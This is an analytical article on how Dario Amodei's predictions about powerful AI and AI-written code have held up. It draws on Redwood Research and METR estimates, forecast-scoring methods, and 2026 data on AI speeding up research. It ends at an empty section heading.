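# Dario Amodei's predictions about powerful AI and how they have held up

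## What has Amodei predicted, and how firmly?

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has made more specific public forecasts than most heads of AI companies. He has said that AI more capable than Nobel Prize winners could arrive by 2026 or 2027. In March 2025 he said that AI would write 90 percent of code within three to six months. He has also put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. The arrival date for more capable AI matters most, because he dates several of his other forecasts from it.

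### Why he extrapolates

Amodei bases his forecasts on a regularity that researchers call scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, and its developers track its average error, the "loss". As they add computing power and data, the loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power law, so each tenfold increase in computing power shrinks it by about the same proportion. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalls that he and his co-founders were among the first to document this pattern. He extends it beyond next-word prediction to "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure".

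He has held some version of this view since 2017. In February 2026, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he had seen little to contradict it. He thinks progress depends mainly on the amount of computing power, the quantity and breadth of the data, the length of training and a goal that can keep scaling, and much less on clever new methods. He said the same pattern now holds for reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks.

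Using a smooth scaling curve to predict a date requires a further, less certain step. Amodei acknowledged this in an earlier interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (August 2023). He said researchers can sometimes predict the loss to several significant figures, but predicting when a model will learn arithmetic or coding is much harder, like predicting the weather on a particular day. He also said that nobody has a satisfying explanation of why scaling works. Someone can therefore fully accept the scaling laws and still doubt that models will reach Nobel-level science in any given year.

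By 2026 Amodei had another reason to expect fast progress. AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and so helping to build the company's next models. He thought models might build the next generation on their own within one to two years.

### What he means by powerful AI

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, set out what he was forecasting. He calls it "powerful AI" and dislikes the more common "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which he finds imprecise and weighed down by science fiction and hype. Powerful AI, as he defines it, has these properties:

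- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels.
- It has every interface that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and internet access. It uses them with more skill than the most capable humans in the world.
- It can take a task that lasts hours, days or weeks and finish it alone, asking for clarification where a smart employee would.
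- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computing resources that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can pursue separate tasks or collaborate as people do.

His summary phrase for all this is a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

That bar is so high that a system could outdo most professionals at most desk work and still miss it, for instance by writing mediocre novels. Amodei told Patel in 2026 that his one "fundamental uncertainty" was about work whose quality is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

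### The 2023 forecast, which came true

The earliest forecast in the sequence had a much lower threshold. In August 2023, Patel asked when AI would be roughly human-level. Amodei answered that a model that seemed like "a generally well educated human" over an hour's conversation could be two or three years away, or between August 2025 and August 2026. He thought the main thing that might prevent it was a deliberate slowdown for safety.

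In February 2026, Patel told Amodei "You were right" about this prediction. He was still somewhat dissatisfied, because he had assumed that such a system would automate large parts of white-collar work, and it hadn't. Amodei had allowed for this in 2023, when he said that such a model might not take over most AI research or substantially change the economy, partly because companies take time to fit new tools into their workflows. Patel's verdict is one interviewer's opinion, not the result of a blind test. A strict reader could also object that an educated human learns on the job in a way that the models of early 2026 did not, but the test Amodei named was an hour's talk, and he deserves credit on that test.

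### From "could" to "we expect"

Amodei first forecast powerful AI itself in the October 2024 essay, and he did so cautiously. He wrote that it "could come as early as 2026" but immediately added that it could take much longer. He then set timing aside and wrote about the consequences.

He went further at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025. TweakTown's *AI could surpass 'almost all humans at almost everything'* quotes him telling the Wall Street Journal that he was "relatively confident" of seeing models "better than almost all humans at almost everything" within two to three years. He hedged there too, saying in remarks quoted by Windows Central that he didn't know whether it would happen in 2027 and that it could plausibly take longer, though he didn't think it would be "a whole bunch longer". His threshold had also changed slightly, since an AI can beat almost all humans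 at biology without beating the best biologists.

Two documents from March 2025 caused most of the later confusion. In a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Anthropic (2025) wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In its blog post about that submission, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and credited the view to *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei had named 2026 there as the earliest plausible date, not the expected one.

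The submission's predictions vary in firmness. Its introduction includes the flat statement that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", a term that ends in January 2029. Its definition of powerful AI is also slightly easier to meet, because Anthropic asked for abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel winners, left writing off the list of fields, and dropped the requirement for millions of fast copies.

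In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei hedged again. He wrote that powerful AI in one to two years was not definite, but that there was a "decent chance" of it, and a "very strong chance" that it would come in the next few years. Journalists did not always keep these hedges. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described his "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would be a reality within a year or two. Amodei has also remembered his own earlier prediction as firmer than it was. In February 2026 he told Patel that in the 2024 essay he had said "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", though he called this a hunch and said he wouldn't be surprised to be off by a year or two.

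### The odds he has given

That February interview is the most useful source on how firmly Amodei believes these predictions, because he gave Patel numbers. He put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90 percent. He attributed about five of the remaining 10 points to shocks such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and five to the possibility that AI never quite masters work that is hard to verify. Later in the interview he raised the ten-year figure to "99%, 95%". He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

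Taken literally, Amodei's estimates of 50 percent within three years and 90 percent within ten imply a 40 percent chance that powerful AI arrives between early 2029 and early 2036. That timeline is considerably less urgent than "a year or two". It also fits poorly with the "very strong chance" from the month before, unless "the next few" years can mean four or five.

To test how strongly Amodei held this belief, Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying as much computing power as it could if he really expected a country of geniuses so soon. Amodei replied that his doubts were mostly about how fast customers would adopt the technology and pay for it, which could take anywhere from one year to, at a stretch, five. If Anthropic committed to spending $1 trillion a year on computing from the end of 2027 and its revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. This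 answer is reasonable, but it makes Anthropic's spending weak evidence about his timeline, since he would hold back even if he felt sure of the technology.

### Why the wording matters

Readers have to judge a prediction given a 25 percent chance differently from one given more than 50 percent. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, made this point about Anthropic's statements in late 2025. It read "we expect" as a probability above 50 percent and "could" as more like 25 percent, and settled on about 50 percent for its own analysis.

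Someone who gave powerful AI a 25 percent chance of arriving in the window should have expected it not to arrive three times out of four. If it doesn't arrive, that counts much more against someone who gave it 75 percent. The Brier score, a common way of scoring forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the event does not occur, a forecast of 25 percent scores 0.06, one of 50 percent scores 0.25 and one of 75 percent scores 0.56. If it does occur, the cautious forecast of 25 percent scores 0.56.

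A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Measuring this takes many forecasts of different events. Amodei's statements about powerful AI all concern one event, so its outcome cannot settle whether he is well calibrated, however many statements he has made.

A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the stated conditions under which it counts as true or false. Amodei has offered only an informal one. If the country of geniuses existed, he told Patel, "everyone in Washington would know it". Redwood Research proposed something firmer, inferring from his definition that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

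- advance AI development without human help, at least about as fast as it would go with human labor;
- do nearly all the remote research work of any given company or laboratory, in most scientific fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

Redwood would call the forecast false if AI is obviously incapable of all three at the start of July 2027. Allowing the extra months is fair because "early 2027" is a loosely worded date. However, Amodei has not agreed to Redwood's criteria.

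### Has the date slipped?

Somewhat. The most recent statement is from June 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote that if the scaling laws continue for "only a year or two longer", powerful AI is likely. Counting each forecast from the day he or Anthropic made it gives these windows:

| Date | Source | Wording | Implied window |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Patel interview | "could happen" (educated conversation only) | August 2025 to August 2026 |
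| October 2024 | Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | "could come as early as" | 2026 at the earliest, no end date |
| January 2025 | Davos, in TweakTown | "relatively confident" (almost all humans) | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, submission | "could emerge as soon as" | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, blog post | "we expect" | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
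| January 2026 | Amodei, *The Adolescence of Technology* | "decent chance" | January 2027 to January 2028 |
| February 2026 | Patel interview | "50/50" | February 2027 to February 2028, maybe 2029 |
| June 2026 | Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential* | "likely", if scaling laws hold | June 2027 to June 2028 |

The size of the slip depends on the starting point. The middle of the predicted window has moved 11 months in the 15 months since the March 2025 blog post, from about January 2027 to about December 2027. If we start instead from what Amodei said at Davos, the end of the window has moved only from January to June 2028. The Davos comparison is fairer to him, since the blog post is the outlier and he may not have written it. Even so, the forecast was "one to two years" in January 2026 and still "a year or two" in June. Five months is too short to conclude much from that, but a forecast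 that always stays the same distance away can never be proved wrong, and it will deserve less patience if he is still repeating it in 2028.

### Forecasts that fall due later

Amodei guessed that powerful AI would deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, including the elimination of most cancer and perhaps a doubling of the human lifespan. He reasoned that about one major discovery a year drives much of the progress in biology and that AI could multiply that rate by ten or more, though experiments on cells and animals would still take time. On what he called an aggressive timeline, the results would come 7 to 12 years after his 2024 essay, between 2031 and 2036. If powerful AI arrives at the end of 2027, the range becomes 2032 to 2037, and if it never arrives, the forecast can't be tested. In May 2025 he also warned that AI could displace half of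 all entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. He allowed the longer range because he expects businesses to adopt AI more slowly than it improves. When he restated the jobs forecast in January 2026, he used both "displace" and "disrupt". Anyone scoring it in 2030 will have to choose between the two, because a job can change a great deal without disappearing.

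## Did AI come to write 90 percent of code?

Amodei's forecast about code had a much shorter deadline than his forecasts of powerful AI, and that deadline has passed. He made it on 10 March 2025 in a public conversation at the Council on Foreign Relations, transcribed as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Asked about jobs, he described a world in which AI writes 90 percent of the code and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...".

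He made the first of these two forecasts more firmly, and it was due to come true between June and September 2025. The second was for March 2026, and he said only that it "may" happen. He gave no probability for either, although minutes earlier he had said he was 70 or 80 percent confident that Nobel-level models would arrive within two to four years.

He also said that a programmer would still have to specify what the app was for, settle the overall design, make the new code work with other people's and judge whether the result was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive while those tasks remained, but that it would eventually take them over too.

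### Where things stood at the deadline

Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. The plainest reading is all the code that professional programmers produce, and on that reading he was wrong. Nobody tracks AI's share of all that code, but Anthropic makes one of the leading AI coding tools and uses it heavily, so AI's share of its code should have been well above the average company's. Even at Anthropic, that share was below 90 percent, at least by the usual way of counting.

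The evidence for this comes from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote for Redwood Research in October 2025, seven months after the forecast. He mainly counted merged code, meaning code that goes into a shared codebase, where colleagues might use it or the company might deploy it. He left out code that models produce during their own training. He included work that nobody would have bothered with before AI, as long as it was work an employee might do.

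On that measure, Greenblatt put the AI share at about 50 percent across the company. A minority of teams had reached about 90 percent. If you also count every script run once and thrown away, he thought the share was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50, though he warned that this was hard to measure and depended on what was counted. His estimates rest partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't fully check them.

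### What Amodei said afterwards

Amodei's own account was looser. In September 2025, six months after the forecast, he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, and that people thought he had been wrong only because the company hadn't fired 90 percent of its engineers. Only the top of that range would meet the forecast. In October he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90 percent of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said that this was the case "on many teams" but not uniformly. Journalists reported his first answer but mostly left out this qualification.

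Greenblatt didn't blame the journalists. He thought the forecast was probably false in a straightforward sense, and that Amodei had called it true without clearly taking that back. He also pointed out that Amodei benefits if people believe that his predictions come true and that AI is advancing quickly. Greenblatt said Amodei's failure to admit a miss worried him more than the over-optimistic forecast did, because Anthropic's plans for reducing catastrophic risk depend partly on people trusting what it reports about its models. He advised against relying on Amodei's off-the-cuff statements unless something more official backs them up.

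He also said in Amodei's favor that people often misquote him. Many dropped the "may" from the twelve-month forecast. Others thought Amodei had predicted that companies would need 90 percent fewer programmers. The transcript doesn't support that reading, although his remark about AI eventually taking the remaining pieces makes the mistake understandable.

In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei how he could say that AI was almost there on software engineering. Amodei said of the 90 percent forecast, "That happened, at least at some places", and named Anthropic as one of them. He called it "a very weak criterion" and listed the much harder steps that follow it: AI writing all the lines, doing 90 percent of a software engineer's whole job, doing the whole job as it exists today, and finally cutting the demand for engineers by 90 percent.

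In that answer, Amodei cleared up the confusion about jobs but repeated the unqualified claim about Anthropic four months after Greenblatt had disputed it. He also said he had made the forecast "eight or nine months ago", when it had been eleven. He may well have been including scripts in his count, which would make the claim about Anthropic defensible, but he didn't say so, and Greenblatt's complaint on this point seems fair.

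### The share in 2026

By early 2026 some individuals had AI write all of their code. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic had engineers who didn't write any code. One employee said in May that they hadn't written any themselves for about five months, or since around the turn of the year.

*When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, which Anthropic published on 4 June, reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code merged across the company as of May 2026, up from low single digits before the company released its Claude Code tool in February 2025. A footnote explains the discrepancy that Greenblatt had found. Anthropic's leaders had included scripts and experimental code in their estimates of 90 percent or more, whereas the 80 percent covers only merged lines. The footnote adds that 80 percent is probably too low, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's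 work and some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools rather than people.

The growth in total output gives a rough check on these shares. According to the same report, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, puts the multiple at 2.5 for the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 for the first quarter of 2026. If humans used to write all the code, then for AI to write 90 percent of the lines at 2.5 times the old output, engineers would have had to type only a quarter as much as before. The share in October 2025 could therefore plausibly have been much lower than 90 percent. At eight times the old output, engineers would have had to type only a fifth less. Since some of them had stopped typing code altogether, Claude's true share may well have passed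 90 percent by the spring.

Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, in an amended filing made with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public, according to an AI-generated brief on a Chinese financial site, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). An automated brief is a weak source by itself, but the French trade press took the same figure from the original filing (Ducellier, 2026, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*). Anthropic, worth almost $1 trillion in June according to Fortune (2026), had plenty of reason to impress investors. But a company can face legal consequences for misleading statements in such a filing, so the figure is closer to the official, specific disclosure that Greenblatt had asked for.

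The evidence for the world's code as a whole is only suggestive. GitHub, the platform that hosts most software projects, recorded about 1 billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025. Anthropic noted that by mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week. If people were still making commits by hand at the total 2025 rate, AI would account for about 93 percent of the new total. But a commit can be one line or a thousand, and much of the growth could come from hobbyists and new users. Amodei told Patel that individual developers and startups adopt coding tools many months before large enterprises do. AI could therefore still be some way from writing 90 percent of professional code.

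Measured from 10 September 2025, the last day of the three-to-six-month window, the delays look like this:

| Whose code? | AI share around the deadline | When it reached 90 percent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All professional programmers | Below Anthropic's | Unknown | Missed; length unknown |
| Anthropic, merged code | About 50 percent | Between May and September 2026 on published figures, perhaps earlier | About 8 to 12 months |
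| Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Closer to 90 than to 50 percent | By February 2026, if Amodei was counting scripts | None to about 5 months |

The middle row is the fairest test, because people usually mean merged code when they talk about how much code an engineer has written. By that measure, AI took 14 to 18 months to do what Amodei had expected in three to six. Greenblatt guessed in October 2025 that it would take 9 to 15 months from the date of the forecast, which was closer but also came close to missing.

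As for "essentially all" by March 2026, it came true for some engineers and not for the company.

### Why the share says little about productivity

An engineer whose AI writes 90 percent of the code does not get ten times as much done, because writing code is only part of the job and the rest takes as long as before.

Suppose writing code takes 40 percent of an engineer's week, and AI cuts that time to a tenth. Coding now takes 4 percent of the old week and everything else still takes 60 percent, so the same work takes 64 percent of the time, a speed-up of 1/0.64, or about 1.6. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the speed-up could not exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The parts of a process that have not sped up limit how much faster the whole can get, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

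Anthropic has run into this limit. As engineers merged more code, reviewing it became a bottleneck, so the company had Claude review changes as well. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported that by August 2026 interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, and that human attention had become the constraint. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

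AI's share of code can also rise without AI replacing any human work, because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have written by hand. Those extra lines raise the share even if they are worth very little. For this reason, Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic's engineers would be less than twice as productive if AI wrote 90 percent of the company's code.

Amodei's own numbers show the gap between how much code AI writes and how much it speeds up the work. In February 2026, he told Patel that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from maybe 5 percent six months earlier. Around that earlier date, August 2025, he was saying that Claude wrote 70 to 90 percent of Anthropic's code. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work (Campbell 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D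 work*). Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code that month.

### How much faster do Anthropic's researchers work?

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and a 2025 METR experiment gives good reason to discount the estimate. Open-source developers in that experiment believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had slowed them down by about 20 percent. They had less practice with AI than Anthropic's staff and used much weaker models, so the experiment is better evidence about the reliability of self-reports than about the speed-up in 2026.

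In July 2026 Kwa instead tried to estimate the speed-up from the eightfold rise in code. He treated research as the output of two inputs, code and everything else, and asked how much more research a person could do with eight times as much code and the same amount of everything else. In the standard economic model for this, Cobb-Douglas, the speed-up is the increase in code raised to the power of the share of working time spent coding. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, which gives a speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Using the 40 percent from the example above gives about 2.3.

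Both figures are higher than the 1.6 in the example because the example assumes that extra code is useless unless all the other work grows in proportion. If that were true, engineers who were 1.6 times as fast would want only 1.6 times as much code, and they would have spent the rest of the time they saved on other things. They actually merged eight times as much code, so either the extra code is useful to them or much of it is worth little.

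Kwa found that the speed-up stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 over a wide range of assumptions about how easily code and other work substitute for each other. It falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code much more than important code. His central estimate was about 2.5, and he thought the speed-up was probably above 2.

These are Kwa's own conclusions, and others at METR disagree with them. He saw three ways in which the real figure could be below 2:

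- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers who had AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines. Taking a value of 1.83 brings his estimate down to between 1.8 and 2.1.
- Researchers may be producing a lot of barely useful code, such as a tool that draws a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other.
- They may spend too much time on code because making it with AI is fun.

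On the other hand, Kwa assumed that AI helps only with code. If it makes the other work even 1.3 times as productive, his estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

The latest data make the first two problems harder to dismiss. In the third quarter of 2026, according to 金融界, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If the filing measures code in the same way as the June report, Kwa's formula gives a speed-up of 6.7, more than double the previous quarter's figure. It is hard to believe that useful output per person more than doubled in three months. More likely, an extra line of code is now worth much less than it used to be. Anthropic's revenue growth also slowed that quarter, and the company returned to an operating loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), though revenue depends on much besides code.

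Making researchers more productive also doesn't speed up AI progress by the same factor, because research needs computing power as well as people. Using a rough formula of Greenblatt's, Kwa calculated that researchers who are 2.8 times as productive would make AI research and development about 1.8 times as fast. To double the pace, they would have to be about 3.5 times as productive. This helps explain why Anthropic reported in April 2026 that AI's contribution was "well short of" doubling its rate of progress, even though its researchers felt four times as productive.

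### Scoring the miss

To judge how much the late arrival should count against Amodei, we need a probability, and he gave none. Greenblatt suggested that if "three to six months" means Amodei's middle guess was four and a half months, Amodei might have put about 65 percent on the event happening by month six. For illustration, suppose a skeptic gave it 20 percent.

AI did not write 90 percent of merged code at Anthropic in time. Amodei had given a miss a probability of 35 percent, and the skeptic had given it 80 percent. A common way to compare two forecasters is to take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. The result is the winner's lead in bits, where one bit means that the winner gave the outcome twice the probability that the loser did. The skeptic gains log2(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits. Greenblatt, who had also expected a miss, estimated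 that he had won a little over 1 bit.

That is a modest loss. Someone who had trusted Amodei and the skeptic equally should now favor the skeptic by about 70 to 30, based on this forecast alone. The "essentially all" forecast counts against him even less. If "may" meant 30 percent and a skeptic had said 5 percent, the skeptic would outscore him by only log2(0.95/0.70), or about 0.4 bits.

The result also depends on which code we count. If we include throwaway scripts and AI's share did reach 90 percent by September 2025, which is possible, then Amodei wins by log2(0.65/0.20), or 1.7 bits. He could have prevented this ambiguity in March 2025 by specifying that he meant Anthropic's merged code.

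## Is powerful AI on course to arrive by early 2027?

The deadline for the forecast of powerful AI hasn't passed yet, unlike the deadline for the forecast about code. Under the criteria that Greenblatt proposed for Redwood Research in November 2025, the deadline is the start of July 2027, and the forecast fails only if AI obviously can't take over AI research, remote scientific research or remote white-collar work by then.

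AI research should be the easiest of these to judge, because employees of the AI companies would notice if the models could do the research without them. The other two could take longer, since an AI needs time to learn how a particular employer works. If a company didn't release its best model, outsiders might have to wait longer still. Greenblatt doesn't require AI to take over all of this work at once, because there may not be enough computing power for that.

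### Why Greenblatt gave it 6 percent

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent. His main evidence was METR's time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled people when an AI has a 50 percent chance of completing it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures this. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, has an AI attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to how long the people took. The time horizon had been growing exponentially for years, and in November 2025 the trend pointed to 16 hours by the end of 2026, or 3 hours at an 80 percent success rate.

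An AI with a 16-hour horizon would still be a long way from automating research. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times know as little about the project as a new hire would. Greenblatt guessed that the horizon on a typical engineering task inside an AI company was about half as long. Full automation would also require AI to beat the best engineers at their hardest work and overcome many remaining weaknesses. He thought it might take another one to four years to get from automated engineering to powerful AI.

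Greenblatt agreed that AI would speed up its own development, but he estimated that making engineers ten times as productive might make AI progress only about 70 percent faster. He also gave little weight to a sudden breakthrough, since breakthroughs big enough to break the trend seem to come about once a decade. He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend itself, because AI had barely been able to do this kind of work 18 months earlier and there wasn't much history to extrapolate from.

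### How 2026 compares with the milestones

Anthropic had published no intermediate predictions, so Greenblatt worked out what 2026 should look like if powerful AI arrived in March 2027. He started from *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which comparable AI arrives in September 2027. He judged that the real world was about four months behind the scenario, so he compressed its remaining 27 months into 17.

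| Date | If powerful AI arrives in March 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers are 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes day-long tasks | Roughly on time: about 2.4 times as fast; tasks of about 6 hours |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; two-week tasks | Close on speed, at about 2.5 times; well short on task length |
| September 2026 | 5 times as fast; tasks of many months | Probably 3 to 4 times as fast; tasks of about 20 hours |
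| December 2026 | AI does all research engineering | A long way off in September, when Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development |

The task lengths are METR's measurements, halved as Greenblatt suggested. The latest are in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. Forty hours is two and a half times what the trend had pointed to, and it arrived before the end of the year. Halving it gives 20 hours. From there, at the same pace, AI would reach two-week tasks around the end of June 2027, a year behind the timeline, and three-month tasks in the spring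 of 2028.

These dates are rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changes by less than 10 percent under different assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the dates by about four months. Doublings also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Some of the early growth in horizons was therefore easy, but the recent growth was not, and it hasn't slowed.

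A more serious worry is that half may be far too generous a conversion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures on how their own staff use AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. The comparison suggests that AI is further behind Greenblatt's timeline on real work than the table implies. It doesn't show that 20 hours is wrong by the same factor, because it uses extrapolations rather than direct measurements, and a higher success rate than the table does.

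### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The figures for engineers' speed through June use Kwa's method. The evidence for the autumn is better for Anthropic than for any other company, because METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October with access to internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents their conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

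METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to a summary on the AI news site Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The public part of the evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or 1.4 times as fast when other developers' models were included. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

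If so, AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.8. Under Kwa's formula, that corresponds to researchers being about 2.8 times as productive, close to what the timeline required in June. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from late November that suggests a somewhat higher figure. People had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from one of two Anthropic models. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6, released in February, achieved in eight. That is a speed-up of 1.8 over an AI that was already useful. Multiplying it by Kwa's figure of 2.4 for the first quarter gives 4.3, not far short of the five that the timeline required in September. But the pilot tested a single task with an automatic measure of success, which is the kind of work AI does best.

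The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration surprised Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) Anthropic's public statements had also been cautious, despite any incentive the company has to exaggerate. In an August report, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible.

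Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected and slower than Amodei's date required. In November 2025, Greenblatt had expected engineers to be only 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026, with AI managing tasks of nearly a day. He had also said that if progress fell between his expectations and the timeline, he would expect powerful AI sooner than before and Anthropic should expect it later. If AI had fully met the June milestone, he would have raised his estimate for early 2027 only to about 15 percent. Since AI met about half of it, a figure between 6 and 15 percent seems reasonable.

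Amodei's more recent dates look better. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. That would be later than the date in the March 2025 blog post, but within the window Amodei gave in June 2026.

### How the skeptics moved

Greenblatt had already changed his mind by April 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15 percent to just under 30. Several new models had beaten his expectations, and he expected companies to train their next ones with much more computing power. He had also watched AI complete software projects that would take people months or years. ("SWE" stands for software engineering.)

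In all of these projects, the AI could easily check its own work. It wrote a set of tests and kept improving the program until the tests passed, so its frequent mistakes rarely mattered. Greenblatt had expected the horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's, but it was about 20 times as long. He had predicted that AI would reach this kind of project around October or November 2026, so it reached this one milestone at least half a year early.

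Greenblatt's own trials also showed the AI's limits. It did between three and twelve months of useful work on two large software projects. On a hard AI research task that required good ideas, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, because it chose poor ideas to investigate and spent most of its effort on small adjustments. He thought this kind of judgment was improving much more slowly than the ability to carry out long tasks, and that AI was still at least several years from matching the best researchers at using expensive experiments well.

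Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They cited faster growth in time horizons and the usefulness of coding agents. Their dates moved slightly earlier again over the following months. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made a smaller change in its *AI 2027 Update*, moving its date for superhuman coders from 2032 to 2031.

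METR's Ajeya Cotra revised forecasts the fastest. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year. In February, METR estimated that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In March, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. The time horizon was about 40 hours in November, so the January forecast was too low and the March one will probably turn out too high, though METR has since changed its set of tasks. Cotra also gave a 10 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026, which looks very unlikely with less than a month left.

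### Which parts of powerful AI exist already?

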